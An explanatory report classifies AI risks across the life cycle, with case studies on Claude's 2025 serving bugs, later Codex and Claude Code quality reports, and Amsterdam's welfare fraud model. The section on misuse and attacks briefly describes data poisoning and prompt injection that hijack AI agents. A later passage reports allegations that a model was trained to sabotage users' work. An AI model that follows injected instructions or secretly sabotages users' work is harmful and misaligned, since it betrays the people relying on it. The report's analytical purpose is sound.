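# Where AI risks arise across the AI life cycle: technical malfunctions, undesirable system properties and negative impacts

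## The life cycle, the contributors and the three kinds of risk

The life cycle of an AI system is the series of stages from choosing a problem for it to solve to withdrawing it from use. People make decisions at every stage, and any of those decisions can cause problems later. A technical malfunction occurs when the system does something other than what its makers built it to do. An undesirable property is a lasting trait that nobody wanted, such as bias or flattery, in a system that runs exactly as built. A negative impact is harm to people, institutions or the environment, and it can come from a system with neither of these defects.

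This three-part division is a working one, not an established standard. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) reviewed the published schemes for sorting AI risks and found that they tend to distinguish technical from non-technical risks. That distinction helps in deciding which department should handle a problem, but less in deciding what to do about it, since a crashed server and a biased model can both count as technical and only the server needs a repair in the ordinary sense.

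### Stages and contributors

A contributor is any person or organisation whose choices shape a system or its effects, such as a data supplier, a cloud host, a hospital that buys the finished product, or a regulator. Most current AI systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system through its construction and shows how much people decide before any learning starts.

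The life cycle starts with problem choice and design. The bank's managers decide what the software should predict (who will repay), how much of the lending decision to leave to it, and what would count as success. Next, contributors assemble the data. They pick a target population, such as residents of one state, past applicants or people with credit cards, and draw a sample from it. They also pick the features to record, such as income and debt history, and the label for the model to predict, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. These contributors, such as a public registry, a survey firm or workers paid to label records, may have no link to the bank.

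Computing infrastructure means chips, data centres, electricity and the software that keeps them running. A loan model needs little of it, while a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which others use to build their own products, needs a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest phase of training such a model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the machines and others rent them, so cloud hosts and power suppliers are also contributors.

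To train a model, engineers choose its type and an objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize. In the loan example, the team has records of 1,000 people. It uses 600 for training and 100 to choose among candidate models, and holds back 300 for the final test. Adaptation then fits the trained model to a purpose. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. Developers also add filters, search tools and a chat window around the model. Bengio and colleagues treat GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as the system around it. A customer may adapt the product further for its own business.

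Testing raises the question of which errors matter, because a loan applicant fears a wrongful refusal while the lender fears a bad loan. A single accuracy figure can hide the trade-off between the two. At release, someone sets the threshold that turns a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or a no, designs the screen that loan officers will see, and decides who gets access. In operation, the organisation using the system makes most day-to-day choices, though the developer may keep changing the underlying model. The last stage is retirement, when somebody decides what replaces the system and what happens to its data. Developers do not always control this stage because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers set in training) for download.

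Published life cycles divide the process differently. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites an OECD version with four phases, each with its own actors and demands for accountability. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, use five stages, and Bengio and colleagues list six. None of the three gives computing infrastructure or retirement its own stage. Both should have one, because a data centre can harm its neighbours before a model exists, and withdrawing a model can harm people who depend on it. The stages also overlap and repeat. For example, a bank's lending decisions affect who has a repayment record, which shapes the data for its next model.

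One organisation may carry out every stage, but often several share them. In a paper on AI supply chains, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an interface, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. Under EU law, the provider is the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

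### A test for telling the kinds apart

A technical malfunction occurs when some part of the system departs from its specification, or from what its makers plainly built it to do. An undesirable property is an unwanted trait that the system has while running as built. A negative impact has occurred if harm followed, whether or not the system malfunctioned or had an undesirable property.

A hypothetical emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week, of whom 100 need a doctor at once. The hospital buys a triage tool that uses symptoms and vital signs to flag urgent patients. The contract requires it to flag at least 85 of every 100 urgent patients. This example ignores false alarms. While the developer was preparing the training data, a script that merged old records misread some birth dates and left most patients aged 75 or over out of the data. This is a technical malfunction because the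 script did something other than what its author built it to do.

Training then ran without error on the records that remained, and the resulting model scores older patients too low. In a typical week the tool performs like this:

| Age group | Urgent patients | Patients the tool flags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 75 and over | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

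The total meets the contract exactly. The finished tool does not crash and follows its specification, but each week 12 urgent patients aged 75 or over join the ordinary queue, compared with 3 younger ones. This stable trait, which neither the developer nor the hospital wants, is an undesirable property. When one of the 12 suffers a lasting injury while waiting, the bug has led, through this property, to a negative impact.

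An impact can also occur without a malfunction or an undesirable property. Suppose the developer repairs the script and retrains the model, and the tool now flags 57 of the 60 younger patients and 38 of the 40 older ones. The hospital responds by cutting the nurses who watch the waiting room from four to two. The 900 non-urgent patients now wait 95 minutes on average instead of 60. Each week, 30 more of them give up and go home, where a few get worse. The tool still meets its specification, and its accuracy is not an undesirable property. The harm came from a staffing decision that the tool made attractive. Conversely, a malfunction may have no impact, as when the tool crashes for ten minutes at four in the morning while the waiting room is empty.

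The questions about malfunctions and properties concern the system, while the question about impacts concerns the world around it, so the answer to all three can be yes for a single episode. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides existing taxonomies in a similar way. Some, such as the causal scheme of the MIT AI Risk Repository, classify incidents by cause, and others, such as the CSET harm scheme, classify them by harm. An incident, as record-keepers use the term, does not require a fault. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it as an event in which the "development, use or failure" of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, loss of property or infringement of rights.

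### Where a problem starts and where it shows

A problem's stage of origin is the life-cycle stage at which its cause entered. Its stage of appearance is the stage at which somebody could first have seen the problem. The triage tool's age gap originated in the data stage, where the script dropped the records. Its stage of appearance is testing, because a tester who split the results by age would have found 95% and 70%. A tester who looked only at the total would have seen 85% and passed the tool, and the hospital might then notice the gap after months of operation, or never. Discovery can therefore come later than appearance, and a long delay between the two usually points to a weakness in testing or monitoring.

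Some risk schemes record only where a risk originates. *Astra* (2026), for example, assigns each risk to development, deployment or usage. But a symptom seldom reveals its origin. Schnitzer and colleagues describe self-driving car software that detects pedestrians less reliably when they have dark skin. The cause may be bias introduced when the training data was collected or prepared. It may also be the model's objective or the measures engineers used to evaluate the model.

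Suresh and Guttag illustrate why this matters with two examples. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and retraining improves the model. A colleague builds a model to rate job applicants from their résumés and finds that it rates women lower. He also adds more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the heart-attack model because its original training data had included too few women. The hiring model was trained on scores that people had given to earlier candidates, and those scores were skewed against women, so adding more records of women added more skewed scores.

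They restate the point as a chain of functions. *X* stands for people's real characteristics and *Y* for the real outcome of interest. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the dataset. A function *r* turns *X* into recorded features *X′*, and a function *t* turns *Y* into a recorded label *Y′*. Training produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, a function *k* scores *f* on test data, and a function *h* combines the model's output with whatever else the decision-maker knows to produce a decision *d*. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, so it could fix the heart-attack model, whose fault was in *s*, but not the hiring model, whose fault was in *t*.

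### Seven sources of harm

On this chain Suresh and Guttag place seven sources of harm, all of which they call biases.

Historical bias can arise even when the data represent the world perfectly, because the harmful pattern exists in the world itself. For example, word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers derived from large amounts of text, associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Translation programs and chatbots that use these embeddings can reproduce the stereotype.

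Representation bias occurs when the sample contains too little of some part of the population. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet was markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, in photographs from Pakistan or India. The triage tool also has this bias, but a bug caused it.

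Measurement bias comes from using proxies for things that cannot be observed directly. Some American courts consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Models of this kind often use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white defendants.

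Aggregation bias results from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Researchers studying Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired local experts to read them, and found that general language tools missed the local meanings of certain emojis and hashtags. Some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

Learning bias comes from engineers' modelling choices. For example, when engineers shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware, it tends to keep what it learned about common cases but not rare ones. Some methods that protect the privacy of people in the training data have a similar effect.

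Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not resemble the people on whom the system will be used. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common collections for testing face analysis, so commercial products could score well overall while performing badly on dark-skinned women. Unlike the other biases, evaluation bias mainly hides a property the system already has, which explains why many such properties are discovered late.

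Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and its use in practice. For example, courts have used risk scores to help decide how long a sentence should be, though the scores only estimate the chance of a future offence.

None of the seven biases requires a bug. Most of them introduce an undesirable property into a system that runs as built, and deployment bias can lead to a negative impact even when the model performs well in isolation. The scheme covers origins in data and modelling well, but it was not meant to cover a corrupted server or a polluting power plant. Suresh and Guttag also warn that their categories overlap.

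### Misuse, attacks and the dispute over bias

The three kinds of risk also cover deliberate misuse. When a fraudster uses a voice generator to impersonate someone's daughter, the generator works as built, so there is a negative impact but no malfunction. There may also be an undesirable property if the developer wanted the product to refuse such requests. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) use the same logic to sort incidents. Under their coding rules, misuse depends on the use that led to the harm, not on whether the system worked.

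Attacks on the system itself are different, because the attacker makes it go wrong. In data poisoning, someone slips malicious examples into the training set, so the problem originates at the data stage but may show only in operation. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to read and follow. Bengio and colleagues describe these attacks as deliberately causing failures. A hijacked agent has departed from its task, but its tendency to follow instructions from strangers existed before the attack and is best treated as an undesirable property that the attacker exploited. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, classing weak screening of inputs as a factor in the system and the malicious page as a factor in its surroundings. *AI Security Map* (2025) notes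 more generally that people can suffer both from attacks on AI and from the misuse of AI that functions properly.

The line between malfunctions and properties is harder to draw, and authors disagree most about bias. For Schnitzer and colleagues, a system's intended function can include treating groups alike. A program that screens job applications and favours men then fails at that function, just as it would if it misread a page. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, likewise lists biases in training data under malfunctions. Suresh and Guttag's concept of historical bias suggests that some bias is not a malfunction, because a model that faithfully reproduces a true pattern in accurate data has no bug for an engineer to find.

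The triage example suggests that the dispute is largely about what belongs in a specification. The contract required the tool to flag 85 of every 100 urgent patients, and it did. Had the contract required 85% in each age group, the tool would have had to flag 34 of the 40 older patients. It flagged 28, so the same behaviour would count as a malfunction. A practical argument for writing fairness into the specification is that the hospital could then reject the tool or demand a repair. But many systems, especially general-purpose models, have no specification detailed enough to settle such questions. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as functioning as "intended by the developer or user", and a developer and a user may intend different things. When the facts allow both readings, it is sensible to follow the rule that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers for its own blurred categories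 and put the factor wherever it best helps to identify a remedy.

### How other divisions compare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control, a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks follow from the wide use of capable AI across society. The report examines two of these, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

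These systemic risks correspond fairly well to negative impacts that occur without a fault. The malfunction group covers more than technical malfunctions. A language model that invents a court ruling is usually running as built, since it was trained to produce likely text, not to check that rulings exist, yet Bengio and colleagues class such inventions as malfunctions. Their grouping has no separate category for undesirable properties. The 2026 edition also covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The grouping works well for a reader who wants to know who might do harm, or on what scale, but is less helpful for locating the problem in a faulty product.

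Schnitzer and colleagues, most of them engineers at the German company Siemens, start from that second need. They define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended function, and they classify each hazard on three axes. The first axis is the life-cycle stage (scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance), which shows when to act. The second is the mode, which shows how to act. Technical hazards, such as a model that fits its training examples too closely, have numerical measures and standard remedies. Socio-technical hazards, such as discriminatory data, also require judgement about social values. Procedural hazards, such as a poor choice of model, arise from how people work and require documented reasons and a second opinion. The third axis is the level, which shows who should act. Developers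 can handle a hazard inside the software, but a hazard in the wider application needs people who know the setting.

Their list contains 24 hazards. Eight belong only to the data stage, eight span several stages, and two belong only to monitoring and maintenance. Those two are both forms of drift between the training data and a changing world. Ten of the 24 are procedural, meaning that they come from people planning or documenting badly. These proportions should not carry much weight, because the list grew out of one industrial project and mainly concerns neural networks. A larger limit is that, by definition, a hazard must threaten the system's intended function, so the list has no obvious entry for the hospital that cut its nurses after buying an accurate tool.

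Allmendinger and colleagues use layers that are closer to the working division. They sort incidents by whether harm first arises in the system's own outputs or behaviour, where people use or encounter the system, or in wider systems such as labour markets and institutions. Among the incidents they could match to filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, 1,107 arose in the system's outputs or behaviour, 472 in human interaction and 315 in wider systems. The count for outputs and behaviour includes both errors and biased results, so it doesn't separate incidents that began with a malfunction from those that began with a property.

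### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies that depend on computers were letting accountability erode. She named four barriers to accountability, among them the habit of blaming the computer and the practice of owning software without being liable for what it does. The barrier most relevant to the life cycle is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome and it may be that no one is clearly answerable for it. Dennis Thompson had applied the phrase to public officials in 1980, in an article that the handbook entry *The Problem of Many Hands* cites alongside Nissenbaum's. Being answerable here means having to explain the outcome and put it right, which is a wider duty than paying compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the same distinction and observes that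 people who focus only on legal liability overlook much of what responsibility involves.

In the triage example, it is hard to say who should answer for the patient's injury. The engineer who wrote the merging script made a small, ordinary mistake and never saw the finished tool. Everyone else can claim to have acted reasonably. The team that trained the model had no particular reason to doubt the data it received. The tester checked the figure named in the contract, which the hospital's buyers had chosen without thinking about age groups. The nurse on duty followed the queue on the screen.

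Long supply chains make this worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and traces it to several causes. One is that suppliers, most likely for commercial reasons, don't share what they know about risks with the organisation that has to manage them. Another is that some risks arise only when several suppliers' work interacts, so they can't be seen until the system is in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the developers of general-purpose models generally have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies that build on those models and the organisations that deploy them know the setting better.

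One response is to match duties to what each contributor can know and do. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something similar, and would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the system. The principle is easiest to apply when one party has both the information and the control. The hospital, for example, knew its waiting times and could rehire two nurses without asking anyone. The principle is harder to apply to the age gap, because the hospital held the records of patients who got worse in the queue, while the developer held the training data and the means to change the model. Neither could have traced the injury back to the script without the other's records.

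## Three faults in serving Claude in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, the family of language models from the US company Anthropic, received worse answers than usual, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering account published that September, traces the decline to three faults in serving, which means running the models on computers to answer users' requests. All three were technical malfunctions because Anthropic aims to give users the same quality of answer whichever hardware handles their request, and for several weeks some users did not get it.

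Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API (an interface that other companies' software can call) and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own optimised code, so a fault can exist on one type and not on the others.

### Short requests on long-context servers

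A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of one million tokens. From 5 August its routing software sent some ordinary, shorter requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to those servers, and the answers were poorer. Anthropic did not explain why the servers handled short requests badly.

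The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way traffic is shared among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is much higher than either share of requests, which is possible because one user can make many requests. For example, someone who starts 50 conversations, each with an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, has a 33% chance of at least one misrouted conversation (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered one request would probably get the follow-ups too. Some users could therefore get poor answers for a whole session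 while others noticed nothing.

The fault was far less common on the cloud platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own services and Vertex AI by 16 September. Bedrock followed on 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

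### Corrupted output

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on the TPU servers behind its own API. To write text, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling software then draws one. Because of the error, an optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

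The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected, but said that a small subset of users might have seen stray foreign characters. The fault did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI. Because the symptom is easy to recognise, the remedy was fairly simple, and Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters whenever it deploys new serving software.

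### Approximate top-k and the missing word

The compiler fault was in the step that picks the most likely next tokens. Sampling software keeps only the most probable tokens, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, because the many unlikely ones would occasionally produce nonsense. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow, especially when a model occupies tens of chips that each hold part of the list. A top-k operation is faster because it finds only the *k* most probable tokens, and an approximate top-k operation is faster still because it is allowed to get some of them wrong. These mistakes should do no harm as long as they are confined to the least probable candidates.

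The fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. At that setting, the software should always have chosen that token. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed numerical precision. Claude's probabilities are in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, can convert some operations to 32 bits for speed, and does so by default. Two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore use differently rounded numbers.

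A small invented example shows how rounding can cost the likeliest word its place. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512. Suppose that a model is completing a sentence about a museum, and that its two best candidates are almost level:

| Next word | Probability | Rounded to bf16 | Value that reaches the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4012 | 0.4004 | 0.4004 (16-bit) |
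| Lyon | 0.4008 | 0.4004 | 0.4008 (32-bit) |

Both probabilities round to 205/512, or 0.4004, in 16 bits. If the comparison uses a 16-bit number for Paris and a 32-bit number for Lyon, Lyon ranks first, and a step that keeps only the top word discards Paris. This reversal happens only when the formats are mixed. The order is right if both numbers are in 32 bits, and the words tie if both are in 16 bits, because rounding can make two numbers equal but can't reverse their order.

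In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August), engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code to fix the mismatch. Believing they had resolved the root cause, they also removed the December workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token, even when it was far more likely than any other. If a token with a 62% chance is dropped, the chances of the remaining tokens are scaled up to total 100%, so a runner-up with a 25% chance now has a 66% chance.

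The bug was hard to pin down because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the fault in the small model Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then pointed to Opus 3, where engineers reversed the change on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, after finding that it was no longer prohibitively slow, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

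The routing and configuration errors arose during operation. The compiler bug arose earlier, in the computing infrastructure, but the workaround had hidden it.

### Why detection took weeks

Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. By then the faults overlapped. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports were inconsistent and looked like a vague general decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

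Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline. One likely reason is that misrouting had little effect on overall scores. If a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, and misrouted requests score ten percentage points lower, then misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 points, while the test's sampling error is about 1.3 points. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 1.6 points. Claude also tends to recover from isolated mistakes, which raises a faulty system's score. And Anthropic did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers were using, so the tests could miss a routing error entirely.

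Anthropic's privacy rules added to the delay. They restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

Other serving software has the same problem. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five programs for running language models, in which over 35% of the bugs caused no crash. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved "silent errors", in which the software returns an answer without any warning while quality falls, in two popular open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang. Lower accuracy was the most common symptom, at 43.8%, and about 19.4% of the cases came from numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma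 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to run the same prompts through the suspect program and a trusted one, and to compare the intermediate results component by component. The difficulty is to tell a bug from ordinary rounding. They use the ratio

*R* = ‖*S* − *F*‖ / (‖*L* − *F*‖ + ε)

where *S* is the suspect program's output, *L* is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, and *F* is the trusted program's output at full precision. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the suspect program suffers only from rounding, *R* should stay near 1, and the first component at which it rises and stays high is the likely culprit. The method found the right cause at the first attempt in 80% of the test cases, for about $30 each. It needs a correct program to compare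 against, however, and it looks for faults in the code for models and chips, so it would not have found requests going to the wrong servers.

### Who saw the faults and who could repair them

Users saw the symptoms first, but they couldn't see the routing, the server settings or the compiler, so they couldn't tell whether a bad answer was the fault of Anthropic, a cloud platform or the wording of their prompt. Anthropic's engineers could inspect and reverse their own changes, but they lacked clear examples. Anthropic said in its post-mortem that users helped isolate the faults by describing specific changes, sharing examples of odd behaviour and reporting patterns across different uses. A single English answer with Thai in it is easier to act on than a hundred complaints that Claude has become worse, because it gives engineers something to search for.

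Only the routing fault reached Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and it did so at low rates, so the two hosts had little to notice. Google also develops the TPU compiler, so its engineers could correct the top-k algorithm itself, but they first needed to see it fail. Anthropic sent them a short program that reproduced the error. Anthropic could stop using the faulty operation without waiting for the correction, but such a workaround protects only the company that adopts it. Other companies that use the same operation need the compiler's maker to repair it, which requires someone to report the fault.

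Anthropic promised evaluations that better tell working systems from broken ones, continuous quality checks on production servers, and tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, investigated similar complaints about its programming agent Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. The team found slightly weaker performance on some older hardware, which it retired, and a sampling bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It had rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer, which removes much of the guesswork that had slowed Anthropic down.

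Even so, the investigation missed a fault in the Codex program that runs on users' own computers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch reports that a security routine had been deleting settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Some calculations then fell back on slow substitutes, and one test took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. The first affected version came out on 1 October 2025. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. Because the code was public, johnzfitch could trace the symptom to its source, which Claude's users could not do.

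The closest parallel from 2026 is a decline in the quality of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, attributes it to three changes to the software around the models, only one of which malfunctioned. On 26 March engineers released a feature that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the feature clear the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The other two changes worked as designed. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, and users disliked the result. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, which contributed to worse code. Under the working classification, these two changes gave the product undesirable properties.

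Several weaknesses from 2025 recurred. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the complaints again looked like normal variation at first. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the reasoning bug from the engineers looking for it, who took over a week to find its cause. Only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed that the length instruction lowered one score by 3%. Checks on the model servers, such as those promised in 2025, would not necessarily have caught these problems, because the servers were working properly. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

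Customers were less patient this time. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need a signal during an incident, not just a detailed explanation several weeks later.

Routing errors later occurred at OpenAI too. In August 2026 a user in the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* posted server data for a request to GPT-5.6 that the smaller GPT-5.5-mini had answered, without any on-screen notice. OpenAI deployed a fix that helped some of the affected users. In its closing reply to another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, OpenAI said that it may also deliberately limit access to models because of activity on an account, and that it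 would not give details of these checks. Users therefore can't always tell a fault from a deliberate restriction.

Anthropic has tried to remove that doubt by stating in both post-mortems that it never degrades its models on purpose. That assurance is now less convincing. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original version of its Fable 5 model in June.

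### Notice to businesses that build on a model

Customers of a company that builds its product on Claude will complain to that company, not to Anthropic. Unless the company hears of a fault in serving Claude, it may spend days looking for a mistake in its own software. Legal duties to report serious incidents do little to help, because those reports go to authorities, not to the company.

The notices came late and were partly wrong. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions an early notice of a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, which fits the dates of the output corruption. The routing fault began on 5 August, but the notice that gave its dates appeared five weeks later, on 9 September, in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). It described the fault as resolved, a week before Anthropic finished installing the fix on its own services. It also named only Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected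 by the other bug, and Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later. Until then, a business using Opus 3 could reasonably have thought it had caused the problem itself. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, while Bedrock customers were still waiting for the routing fix.

A useful notice would give the model, platform, dates and symptoms as soon as engineers suspect a fault, with corrections later if necessary. Ideally, it would also list the affected requests so that businesses could recheck the resulting work. Anthropic counted the misrouted requests, so it presumably had the records to compile such a list. Customers also need notice of repairs. Anthropic warned that its exact top-k operation might slightly change which tokens pass the probability threshold, and that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

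Businesses can do some monitoring themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares the token probabilities a model returns at different times and tests whether they have shifted by more than the usual noise. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned such probabilities on request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for cheap tests that an ordinary customer can run, and lists routing errors as a possible cause of a change. Such tests can detect a change but not identify its cause. They are also better at detecting changes that affect every request than rare faults. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a customer sending one test request a day would wait 125 days on average for one to be misrouted.

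## Bias in the data and design of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after a short trial on live applications. The model ran as built, so its bias was an undesirable property rather than a malfunction.

Amsterdam gave the model's code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented the reporters from seeing applicants' records, so they wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, so small differences in the results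 deserve little weight.

### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send a doubtful one to the enforcement department. Investigators there may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports his figures.

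Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud because an honest mistake can also justify an investigation. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to enforcement.

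The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone in the income department made the decision.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up the contributions of its features so that people can see what raised or lowered a score. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's own manual, explains why such omissions may not be enough to prevent bias. In its example, a school removes nationality from an admissions model, which still rejects nearly all foreign applicants because postcode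 is closely related to nationality.

### Labels from earlier investigations

The city trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. Each label came from the judgement of city employees, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

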